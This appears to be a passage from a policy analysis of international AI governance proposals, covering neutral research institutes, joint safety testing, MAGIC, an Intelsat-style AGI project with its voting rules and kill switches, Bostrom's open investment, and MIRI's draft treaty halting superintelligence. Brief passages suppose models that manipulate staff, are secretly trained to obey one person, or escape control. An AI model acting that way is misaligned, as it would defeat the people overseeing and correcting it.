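Switzerland's foreign ministry and the technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne launched a more modest project with a wider reach, the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), at Davos in January 2024. Partners include Data Science Africa and a Finnish supercomputing centre. The network offers computing time and expertise to researchers who can't afford them, especially for work on development in poorer countries. It is useful and gives rivals no reason to object, but it doesn't include the companies that build frontier models.

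CERN's work on AI also avoids the difficult cases. In October 2026 it agreed with the French company Mistral to build Flare, a model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. CERN says the whole physics community will be able to use the results. It can share a model that identifies particles for the same reason it can publish papers about them.

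#### A safety research centre

The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023 was the purest version of the third aim. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, starts from the same aim but goes much further in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He describes a civilian project in which a growing group of companies and countries would first build highly secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety and agree on a plan for building AI well beyond human level. They would build it only after these steps, and would share the benefits around the world.

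Brundage argues that the best security and safety engineers are scattered across competing organisations, so each helps only one project. A project with a large lead could also take its time over safety, because no small competitor could overtake it by cutting corners. The order of the steps is sensible, because a group that pooled its most advanced methods before securing its computers would make those methods easier to steal. Brundage points out that the first step would be worth taking even if the later ones never happened.

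Gaining a lead would be difficult because the project would have to absorb or overtake the companies now in front, which brings it close to proposals for a single international AGI project. Brundage suggests that America's National Security Agency might regularly try to break into the project's systems to test them, but admits that too much government involvement could make the project look like an arm of the security state, as it surely would to China. He says the idea has a low "policy readiness level", meaning that nobody has yet worked out a plan that gives companies and governments enough reason to join.

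### Safety research that countries already share

Countries already cooperate in some ways without a new laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how to manage its risks. Britain commissioned it after hosting the first AI safety summit in 2023, and experts nominated by some 30 countries, including the United States and China, advised on it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second, which the United States declined to back, in February 2026. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel. Reports like these give governments a common set of facts, but they summarise existing research.

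The Singapore Consensus of 2025 proposes priorities for AI safety research. More than a hundred researchers met in Singapore that April, including people from leading American companies and Chinese universities. They grouped the priorities into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. They argued that even competitors gain from sharing some of this work. But the participants spoke only for themselves, and the document does not bind governments or fund research.

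Ten national AI safety institutes, counting the EU's, formed a network in November 2024 and ran a first joint test on a version of Llama, whose weights Meta had published. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that the test used software from two members, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Later rounds compared models' behaviour in different languages and tested AI agents for fraud and leaks of private information.

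Published weights made joint testing easy, because each institute could run the same model without a company's permission. Testing an unreleased model takes more trust. The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024, but their countries are close allies, and OpenAI, an American company, consented. China does not belong to the network, which limits how much joint testing can help with the rivalry that matters most, between China and the United States. The methods could still become a common standard if Chinese laboratories adopt them.

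### Which topics rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues consider what could go wrong if rivals worked together on each of four kinds of AI safety work. Joint research might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere or help a lagging rival catch up. It might also reveal secrets about other technologies, or let a partner do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Area | What makes sharing easier or harder | Main danger |
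|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as proving how much compute a training run used | It can confirm a claim without revealing much else | A partner hides a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols, such as rules for reporting incidents | They mostly write down what everyone already knows | Governments bend the rules to favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers | The same machines serve many purposes | A partner uses them to build dangerous systems |
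| Evaluations, such as tests of hacking ability | A good test shows how to get the most out of a model | Testers learn methods or secrets that help an attacker |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. One Cold War precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to check limits on nuclear tests. In the early 1960s, the United States also shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. A Soviet accident would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

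The differences within each area matter as much as those between areas. Rivals could safely work together to test whether a model makes biased statements, but testing whether it can attack a power grid might require each to explain how its own grid works. An evaluation that includes a technique for getting better answers from a model can help a rival improve its models as well as measure them. Asking a model to "think step by step" began as one such technique, and developers later built the idea into their products. For verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in public and paying outsiders to look for flaws, so that hidden backdoors are more likely to be found.

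Their analysis does not treat alignment, the problem of making a model pursue the goals its developers intend, as a separate area. Alignment is probably the research a safety centre would most want to do, and also the hardest to separate from capability. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models better behaved but also more useful and easier to sell. A rival that received the next such technique would get a better product as well as a safer system.

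That may still be a good trade. If losing control of a powerful system in China would endanger Americans, the United States gains when Chinese developers have better safety methods. The gain shrinks if those methods also help China catch up. Shared safety research could also encourage both sides to go faster if it makes advanced AI look manageable, even if problems remain. This follows from the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which states pause when they fear losing control and race when they don't. The risk of false reassurance is a reason to publish findings about what safety methods fail to do along with the methods.

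### What a neutral host can offer

Switzerland or Austria could give an AI institute much of what CERN and IIASA received, including protection from local courts, tax exemptions and a place where scientists from rival countries can meet. But neither country can supply the leading AI models or the companies that make them.

Getting chips would be an early difficulty for a neutral institute. Soviet negotiators once hinted that they might join IIASA only if it were exempt from the American embargo on selling computers to the Soviet Union. The Americans ignored the hint, and American export rules still applied to IIASA's equipment in Austria. AI chips are in a similar position today. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries, including Switzerland, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May before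 it took effect. A neutral institute that relied on American chips would need permission from the US government, which might refuse if Chinese researchers were going to use them.

Getting models to study would be easier. Most Chinese developers publish their weights, so the institute could examine those models without asking permission. The best downloadable models are only months behind the closed ones, which is close enough for much safety research. But the institute would need the consent of companies, most of them American, to get training data, internal records of accidents and unreleased models, where new dangers may appear first.

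A neutral country can also build its own model. In September 2025 the Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus with its weights, training data and code. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token). That is more than DeepSeek-R1 used, but Apertus is well short of the frontier. It is useful for open research but can't replace access to the most capable systems.

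Staff would be expensive. IIASA paid less than American institutions, so the US government topped up the salaries of some Americans there. Doing the same for AI researchers would cost far more now. Juijn and colleagues mention companies offering leading researchers millions of dollars in shares. Fixed-term contracts like IIASA's might help, since a researcher could spend two years at a neutral institute without leaving industry for good. Employers would still worry about what knowledge the researcher took to the institute and brought back.

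IIASA could operate without strict security because it had nothing worth stealing. An institute that held the weights of a frontier model would need strict security and would have to decide which nationalities could enter which rooms. Because neutrality is worth less the more secret material an institute needs, its members would probably argue over who guarded it, and formal neutrality would not settle the argument.

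Verification research avoids much of this problem, because it can use open models and ordinary chips. For example, neither American nor Chinese engineers would trust a device that records a data centre's compute use if the other side had built it alone. Both sides could design the device at a neutral laboratory, take it apart, try to cheat it and publish what they find. IIASA's acid rain model served a similar purpose for governments that did not want to rely on each other's figures. But only the American and Chinese governments could require companies to install the finished device.

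## Proposals for one international project to build AGI

Some researchers propose that several governments run a single project to build AGI and ban everyone else from trying. Unlike a neutral institute, which would leave the leading AI companies free to keep racing, this would end the race among the project's members. It would also make whoever controls the project extremely powerful, so it matters a great deal who can vote on its decisions and who holds its computers.

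### One laboratory and a ban everywhere else

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed one highly secure laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, much as the Atomic Development Authority would have been the only producer of plutonium. Member states would ban all other training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Cloud computing companies, which already track how much computing their customers use, would refuse larger jobs. Members would also keep a directory of advanced chips and withhold them from countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

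MAGIC's researchers would first try to match the capabilities of existing models with designs they could prove safe, and only then make those designs more capable. If they couldn't prove safety, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would work in separate compartments on computers cut off from the internet, and could face prison for leaks. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a site because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

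The laboratory needs the ban because safer designs will probably be slower to develop and less capable at first. Cheaper, riskier designs would beat them in an open market. A laboratory that waits for proof of safety while its competitors keep building will soon be irrelevant.

The ban also depends on the laboratory. Countries that give up advanced AI would want something in return, and MAGIC would offer them scientific results, such as new medicines, and later a share of the economic gains. Its research could also eventually allow governments to lift the ban. Otherwise, they would have to enforce a limit indefinitely, even as better algorithms made it harder to police.

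Some of that research would be too dangerous to share, though. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method that gets the same ability out of a smaller neural network. This could make a model easier to understand, but applying the method to the largest networks would produce a much more powerful system. They therefore suggest letting every country join the ban but giving only a few people access to the most advanced research, which means most members would have to trust a laboratory they couldn't enter.

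The proposed limit is now low enough to forbid even Apertus, the Swiss academic model, which used about six times the permitted compute. Hausenloy and colleagues expected the limit to fall over time, so the ban would cover more and more ordinary research.

They deliberately did not address political feasibility, except to suggest that the United States and a few other countries could start with national bans and build a treaty on them. The philosopher William MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, starts instead from what the United States might accept. His model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

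### How the United States shared its satellites

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes the origins of Intelsat. In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but well ahead in communications satellites. The telephone company AT&T planned a satellite system that would mainly have served rich countries. President Kennedy wanted a worldwide network that would win the United States influence in poorer countries, and in 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build it with other nations.

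The United States had the money and technology to build the network alone. It chose partners because a network imposed by one country would have been poor propaganda, and because it needed other countries to allow ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. It kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, where it feared Soviet delays and a rule of one country, one vote. It negotiated instead with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. They had an interim agreement by August 1964, two years after Congress acted.

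In an interview for the COMSAT History Project, an American negotiator recalled the early Intelsat as "very much a creature of the United States". COMSAT managed the system, and votes were proportional to investment. The United States began with 61% of the votes, according to the CIA.

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists fourteen kinds of major decision. Each needed 12.5 more votes than the largest member held. At the start the United States held 61 of the 100 votes, so a major decision needed 73.5, and neither the United States nor the other members together could pass one alone. If members disagreed for 60 days over certain matters, such as a budget or a launch, the extra 12.5 votes fell to 8.5. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5, enough to pass a decision with the United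 States, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

New members could take at most 17% of the votes, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. The American share, initially 61%, therefore could not fall below 50.6% (61 × 0.83).

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they were temporary, and everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would give Europe a better bargaining position later. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% and took management away from COMSAT. By then the United States had got most of what it wanted. It had chosen the type of satellite, and the network reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and undersea cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

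The Soviet Union was invited to join Intelsat in 1964 but stayed out. According to the CIA, it would have had about 0.5% of the votes. It also saw the goal of a "single" global system as hostile to its own satellites. In November 1971, its bloc signed the *Agreement on the establishment of the "Intersputnik" international system* (United Nations, 1973) in Moscow, founding a rival that remained small.

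Intelsat could work without the Soviet Union because a rival telephone network did it little harm, but a rival AGI project might be catastrophic. Intelsat is good evidence that a leading country will share a valuable technology if it keeps most of the control, but it provides little evidence about whether such an organisation could stop outsiders from developing the technology themselves.

### Intelsat for AGI

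MacAskill sets out his plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). The paper defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, a stricter definition than many authors use.

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, are important to making advanced chips. Taiwan is even more important, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan and China could both buy shares as ordinary members.

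| Who holds the shares | Share of equity | Do the shares carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half split equally and half by population | Unclear for non-members |
| Other buyers, in stages | 23% | Only if the buyer is a state |

The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would agree to ban anyone on their territory from training a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP without the project's approval. The project would supervise the runs it approved to check that the developer wasn't making a model that could meaningfully automate AI research. The limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. At the chip speed used earlier, a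 cluster equal to a million H100s would take about 29 days to reach it, so the rule would affect very few companies.

Non-members that respected the limit and did not attack members would be "in good standing". They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut non-members that were not in good standing out of all AI-related trade. As with Intelsat, the terms would be temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

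### Who could outvote whom

The United States would decide most questions alone, since 52% is a majority. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that giving allies a real say in only a few decisions can provide most of the benefits of an international project.

Those major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. They include choosing the company, deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting limits on the values it is trained to follow. One such limit should prevent a model from being loyal to a single country or person.

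The United States has 52% of the vote and the other shareholders have 48%, so the United States can block any decision. To pass a major decision, it needs another 14⅔ percentage points. The eight other founders together have 15, which is barely enough. The United States could also get votes from other states, but it would still need five of the other founders to agree.

Any four of the eight other founders could therefore block the United States, even though they would own just 7.5% of the project if the eight divided their 15% evenly. Blocking the United States by votes alone would be much harder, because opponents would need more than a third of the total vote, and the other founders and the countries in good standing would have only 25% between them.

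The need for six founders is the main check on American power, but it appears only in MacAskill's summary of the plan. The draft treaty that follows requires only two thirds of the votes. The omission is probably an oversight, but a government that signed the treaty as written would give up its best protection against American power.

That protection matters more because company-owned shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or about 67.5%, and would reach two thirds alone. The same would be true at the start, before the project had sold any of the 23%, unless it counted the unsold shares.

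The problem is worse if non-members' shares also carry no votes. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and offers non-members only a share of the profits. The table shows the American share of the votes if all of the 10% goes to non-members.

| | The 10% carries votes | The 10% carries no votes |
|---|---|---|
| States buy the whole 23% | 52% | 57.8% |
| Companies buy the whole 23% | 67.5% | 77.6% |

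If the 10% carries votes, companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 points for the United States to reach two thirds of the votes alone, so one or two interested governments could prevent it. If the 10% carries no votes, companies would need to buy only 12 points.

Intelsat avoided this problem by requiring a fixed number of votes on top of the largest member's, so the United States always needed partners, however large its share. MacAskill's proposal could use the same rule, or fix each state's votes regardless of who buys shares. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar favour fixed votes for a different reason. After AGI, a country might be able to increase its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens, which would let it take over any project that allocated votes by population.

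### What would hold the strongest member to the deal

Enforcing the agreement would also be a major decision, so the United States could veto any action against itself. Baruch wanted to deny the Soviet Union the same kind of veto in 1946. To address this, MacAskill proposes physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be in other founding countries, the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and nobody could unlock the model's weights unless six founders agreed.

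One way to lock the weights is to split the digital key among the founders using Shamir's secret sharing. The key is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each founder holds one other point on the curve. If the curve were a straight line, two points would be enough to find the crossing, but one would not. A more complicated curve can require six points, so that any six founders can recover the key, while five learn nothing about it.

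The lock would protect stored weights better than a model in use, because computers normally have to decrypt a model to run it, and a government that controlled the building might copy it then. Six of the other eight founders could also unlock the weights without the United States, although they could never outvote it, so an American negotiator would surely demand that the American piece be required to unlock them.

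The kill switches raise similar problems. If any founder could use them alone, even a small one such as New Zealand could shut down the whole project. If the data centres had no outside connections, to prevent theft, nobody could trigger the switches remotely. MacAskill admits in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* that the United States might not accept the switches. A milder version would give each founder its own share of the chips, which it could destroy if others broke the agreement. That would slow a founder that broke the agreement, but the United States would still have half the chips.

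None of this ensures that the project would stop if its researchers found something dangerous. Starting a larger training run isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could approve one alone, as long as it followed a safety policy that two thirds of the votes had approved. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes stricter rules for a project run by the US government. A supermajority of a board of technical experts would have to approve each step before staff could train a model, refine it, use it inside the project, or give it access to more systems. Staff would first have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step is safe. If they couldn't, work would stop. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks pauses are likely, because nobody yet knows how to make a full safety case for models much more advanced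 than those of 2025.

Any technical employee could also halt a training run immediately by sending a request to a senior colleague who had been kept away from the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from higher up. Other safeguards include protected channels for dissent, internal auditors, a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe, and limits on how far AI may speed up the project's own research. Another group would plan for crises such as the theft of the model's weights. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes funding work on verifying international limits, so that the United States could still choose an international agreement instead of a race.

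These rules would also suit an international project. They would require broad agreement to continue, which would correct a weakness in MacAskill's voting system. But the founders would have to agree on who appointed the board. If the United States chose the board's members, the other founders would gain little from it.

### Why the United States might join

The partners would share the cost, help recruit talented researchers, and promise the project first access to advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that leading chip factories cannot currently replace, which gives the Netherlands far more bargaining power than it had over satellites. MacAskill also writes that allies could threaten to withhold equipment, supply China instead, close their markets to American AI, or start their own project, as European countries created Airbus to compete with Boeing.

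The financial argument is weaker than it looks. MacAskill says that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The American government would pay $520 billion of that, whereas private investors pay for training runs now. The promise of chips also cannot be fully kept without Taiwan. MacAskill suggests that Taiwan might get cheaper shares in return for providing factories, but China would probably object to any deal that strengthened Taiwan's position.

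Carrying out the allies' threats would hurt the allies too, so the threats are believable only if allied governments fear something much worse. MacAskill distinguishes between American leaders thinking AI is about as important as electricity and expecting an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. A joint project is more likely if they expect an explosion, because allies afraid of losing all power might carry out their threats. But MacAskill thinks leaders probably won't expect one. If they did, they would also have the strongest reason to keep AGI for themselves.

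MacAskill has become more hesitant about the proposal since he first wrote it. He now thinks it is more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Forethought does not currently plan to continue the work.

### Concentrated power, speed and China

Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain. Their main worry is that a merger would concentrate power. Competing companies have the expertise to notice if a rival secretly trains its AI to obey one person, and a reason to expose it. They also compete to sell their best systems, while a single project could keep the most advanced AI for itself. A well-designed project could license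 its models to many sellers and accept checks on its power, but its leaders could later abandon those rules more easily than anyone could end competition between companies.

In *AGI and World Government*, MacAskill and Hadshar consider how a successful project could become a world government in practice. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might be able to disarm other countries and stop them from building their own. They would rather have several democracies in charge of such a project than a single government or a company's chief executive. This preference is consistent with the worry about concentrated power, because an international project may well be safer than a purely American one and still be more dangerous than several well-regulated companies.

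Governing by committee would also slow the project down. It could then lose its lead over competitors, which is supposed to give it time for safety. Bureaucratic mistakes could also lead to disaster. MacAskill limits these risks by leaving most decisions to the United States, which makes the project faster but less international.

The project's much larger training runs would bring AGI sooner. MacAskill accepts this because a project with a long lead could stop for a few months at the most dangerous stage. But that pause would depend on a decision made after the acceleration had already happened. Hadshar and Davidson point out that governments may find it harder to pause if they justify the project as a way to beat China.

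China might also respond by merging its own companies or trying harder to steal the weights. MacAskill invites it to join, but the terms look a lot like those the Soviet Union refused in 1964. If every country were in good standing, China's share of the free 10% would be just under 1% of the project. Even if it also bought the whole 23%, it would have about 24%, too few votes to block a major decision. It would have to stop its own largest training runs in return for a minority stake in an American-led project. If it refused, members would cut it out of AI trade, but this threat is weaker because China already faces limits on buying American chips.

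Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a US-led partnership of allies and companies, built in phases. The second phase is a pilot project. Later phases would increase investment, absorb the remaining projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Starting small would let governments learn whether they could run such a project before giving it a monopoly. But by the time negotiations with China began, a single Western project would have most of the world's computing power. China might then feel it had to make a deal, or it might have spent years preparing to do without one.

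### Banning less

MacAskill later suggested that most proposals, including his own, would ban too much. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, he argues that the project needs a monopoly only on very large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at producing catastrophic technologies such as engineered germs. He worries most about automated AI research because it could turn a manageable system into superintelligence too quickly for anyone to respond.

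Companies could keep building and selling other advanced systems. Governments would encourage the kinds that help people cope with rapid change, such as AI for forecasting, policy advice and negotiating agreements. Allowing this commercial work would make the project more acceptable to industry and reduce other countries' incentive to race, since they could still buy most of the benefits. Very few companies could afford training runs above the limit, so the project could test their models during training and place supervisors in their offices.

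The ability to do AI research is hard to separate from other abilities. Companies want models that are good at programming and mathematics, which are also useful for building AI. Outsiders might also be able to add this ability to a permitted model with a little extra training. MacAskill recognises that these problems may be too hard to solve. He compares the rule to laws against fraud, which work without a complete definition of fraud. But courts usually deal with fraud after it happens, whereas a single undetected violation of this rule could cause the disaster the project was meant to prevent.

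### Shares in companies instead of a treaty

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes keeping AGI development in private companies. People, funds and governments everywhere would be able to buy shares in these companies, including rivals of the country where the companies are based. One country might own up to 20% of a company. A company might reserve shares that carry many more votes than others for countries that accept common rules for responsible AI. The host government would still regulate safety and could stop a dangerous product.

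Much of what Bostrom proposes already exists, so it would be quick to set up and would need little public money. Bostrom also thinks American property law may protect foreigners better than a treaty would. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to share nuclear technology, and they later agreed to continue after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. Under American law, Congress can override even a ratified treaty by passing a later statute, but the Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, including foreigners' property.

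But compensation may not satisfy other governments. One of Bostrom's own examples is an 1868 treaty that guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux. The army seized the land after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the United States owed the Sioux about $100 million, but they have refused the money because they want the land back. A country that feared domination by American AGI would be in a similar position, since a payment for its shares would not restore its influence.

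Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than a project owned by the US government. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned the whole project equally and nobody else owned anything, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and the comparison is not an argument against MacAskill's plan, which gives some equity to every country in good standing. Readers of Bostrom's paper objected that open investment would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors, although governments could tax part of it.

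Open investment would do little by itself to slow the race, because several AGI companies would keep competing and a single company would need the same ban on rivals as MAGIC or Intelsat for AGI. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. He doubts that the United States and China would currently close their own projects in favour of any joint one, but suggests that if their views changed enough to make that possible, they might accept either a shared company or a treaty organisation. He concedes that China might still prefer an organisation run by governments. China has good reason to, since as a shareholder it would give up its own programme for a stake in a company that the US government could regulate, tax and forbid to sell to China.

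## A draft treaty to halt work toward superintelligence

Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a worldwide limit on AI training, with one laboratory allowed to continue, whereas a halt would impose the limit without that laboratory. Miotti and Wasil turned the idea into treaty language in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Scher and colleagues published the most detailed version in November 2025, an agreement with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a book that year that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt their agreement.

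### Purpose and government

Under Article I, each member would promise not to build superintelligence, to stop anyone on its territory from building it, and to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the agreement would presume that anyone who broke the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. Like the red light in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, this presumption would let other governments act without proving what a project was for.

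The United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council, and both would have to approve every decision. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and update the limits, subject to either country's veto. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

Other countries would follow the rules without a vote. In return, they could keep buying and using AI chips under supervision, while members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter projects in those countries. That is plausible while so few firms make the chips. But the most important of these firms is in Taiwan, which China would not accept as a fellow signatory.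 Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspection through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

### The training limits

The table sets the draft's limits beside figures from Scher and colleagues and from MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

| Compute used in training | Rule | What falls in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week's work for 16 H100 chips |
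| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Up to two years' work for 16 H100 chips |
| 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Banned | DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10<sup>24</sup>), DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10<sup>24</sup>) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10<sup>24</sup>) |
| Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Banned | About 30 models by 2025, starting with GPT-4 |

These times assume fast, low-precision arithmetic. They would be about two and a half times as long at the chip speed used earlier for the comparison with nuclear inspections.

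By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP each. Under the draft treaty, people could keep using these models, and developers could adapt them with up to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training.

A developer planning a training run between the two main limits would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing at the site, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. A Swiss university that wanted to train a model a tenth the size of Apertus would therefore need consent from both the American and Chinese governments. The technical body could make exceptions, even above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, for work such as self-driving cars, medicine and safety testing.

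Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. The threshold is low so that any unmonitored cluster would be too slow to reach the forbidden level in a useful time. But Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

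### Why limits on chips are not enough

AI would keep improving under a fixed limit on compute because algorithms keep getting better. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a run of *C* FLOP can achieve what would have taken *C* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup> FLOP at the start.

Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods roughly triple what a given amount of compute can do each year. After four years, a legal training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would match one of about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today. After two and a half years, one H100 chip could do the work of 16 today. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong.

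Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut compute needs about sevenfold on its own. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that counting chips would be useless.

Article VIII would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on better AI chips and on training methods that spread the work over many small sites. The technical body would class each topic as either prohibited or controlled, meaning officials could review the work. Members would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

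American courts might not allow this. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such a law violates free speech.

### Six stages

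Scher and colleagues describe one route by which governments might work up to the full agreement:

1. The American and Chinese leaders promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical systems such as power grids and hospitals. Both governments start tracking chips and fund research on verification.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems, and warn each other of large training runs.
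3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check them.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on alignment while governments prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

By December 2026 the two governments had taken small steps towards the first two stages, though neither step restricts what companies may train. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, but the agreement did not appear in any written statement.

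An earlier version of the draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, advised against taking smaller steps first, because the situation was already out of hand. A staged route is more realistic, but it leaves companies free to build larger models until the fourth stage. By then a halt may be much harder to enforce. One reason, according to *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, is that governments will find secret projects harder to catch if a single person with a good AI model can do research that once took a team of PhDs.

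### Enforcement, from questions to air strikes

A member that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, which the accused would have to give within five days. The accuser could then ask the Council for a short-notice inspection. If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

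Force is meant to be a last resort. Except in an emergency, a state would first try trade and financial restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that attacked would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not annex territory or try to change the target's government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

This procedure has a serious gap. Both an inspection and a finding that a member has broken the agreement need the Council's consensus, and the draft does not make the accused member stand aside. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection of a suspected site at home. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no single country that power. Inspectors at declared sites and each country's intelligence services might still find signs of a secret project elsewhere, but the accuser could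 then only impose sanctions, attack or leave the agreement. Removing the accused member's vote would fix this, if both governments would accept it.

Leaving the treaty would also be hard. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and then remove or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After it left, the remaining members could still attack it if it started working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond any withdrawal clause they could readily find.

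### How a halt would end

The agreement would have no expiry date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt could last for decades. They suggest conditions for lifting it, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

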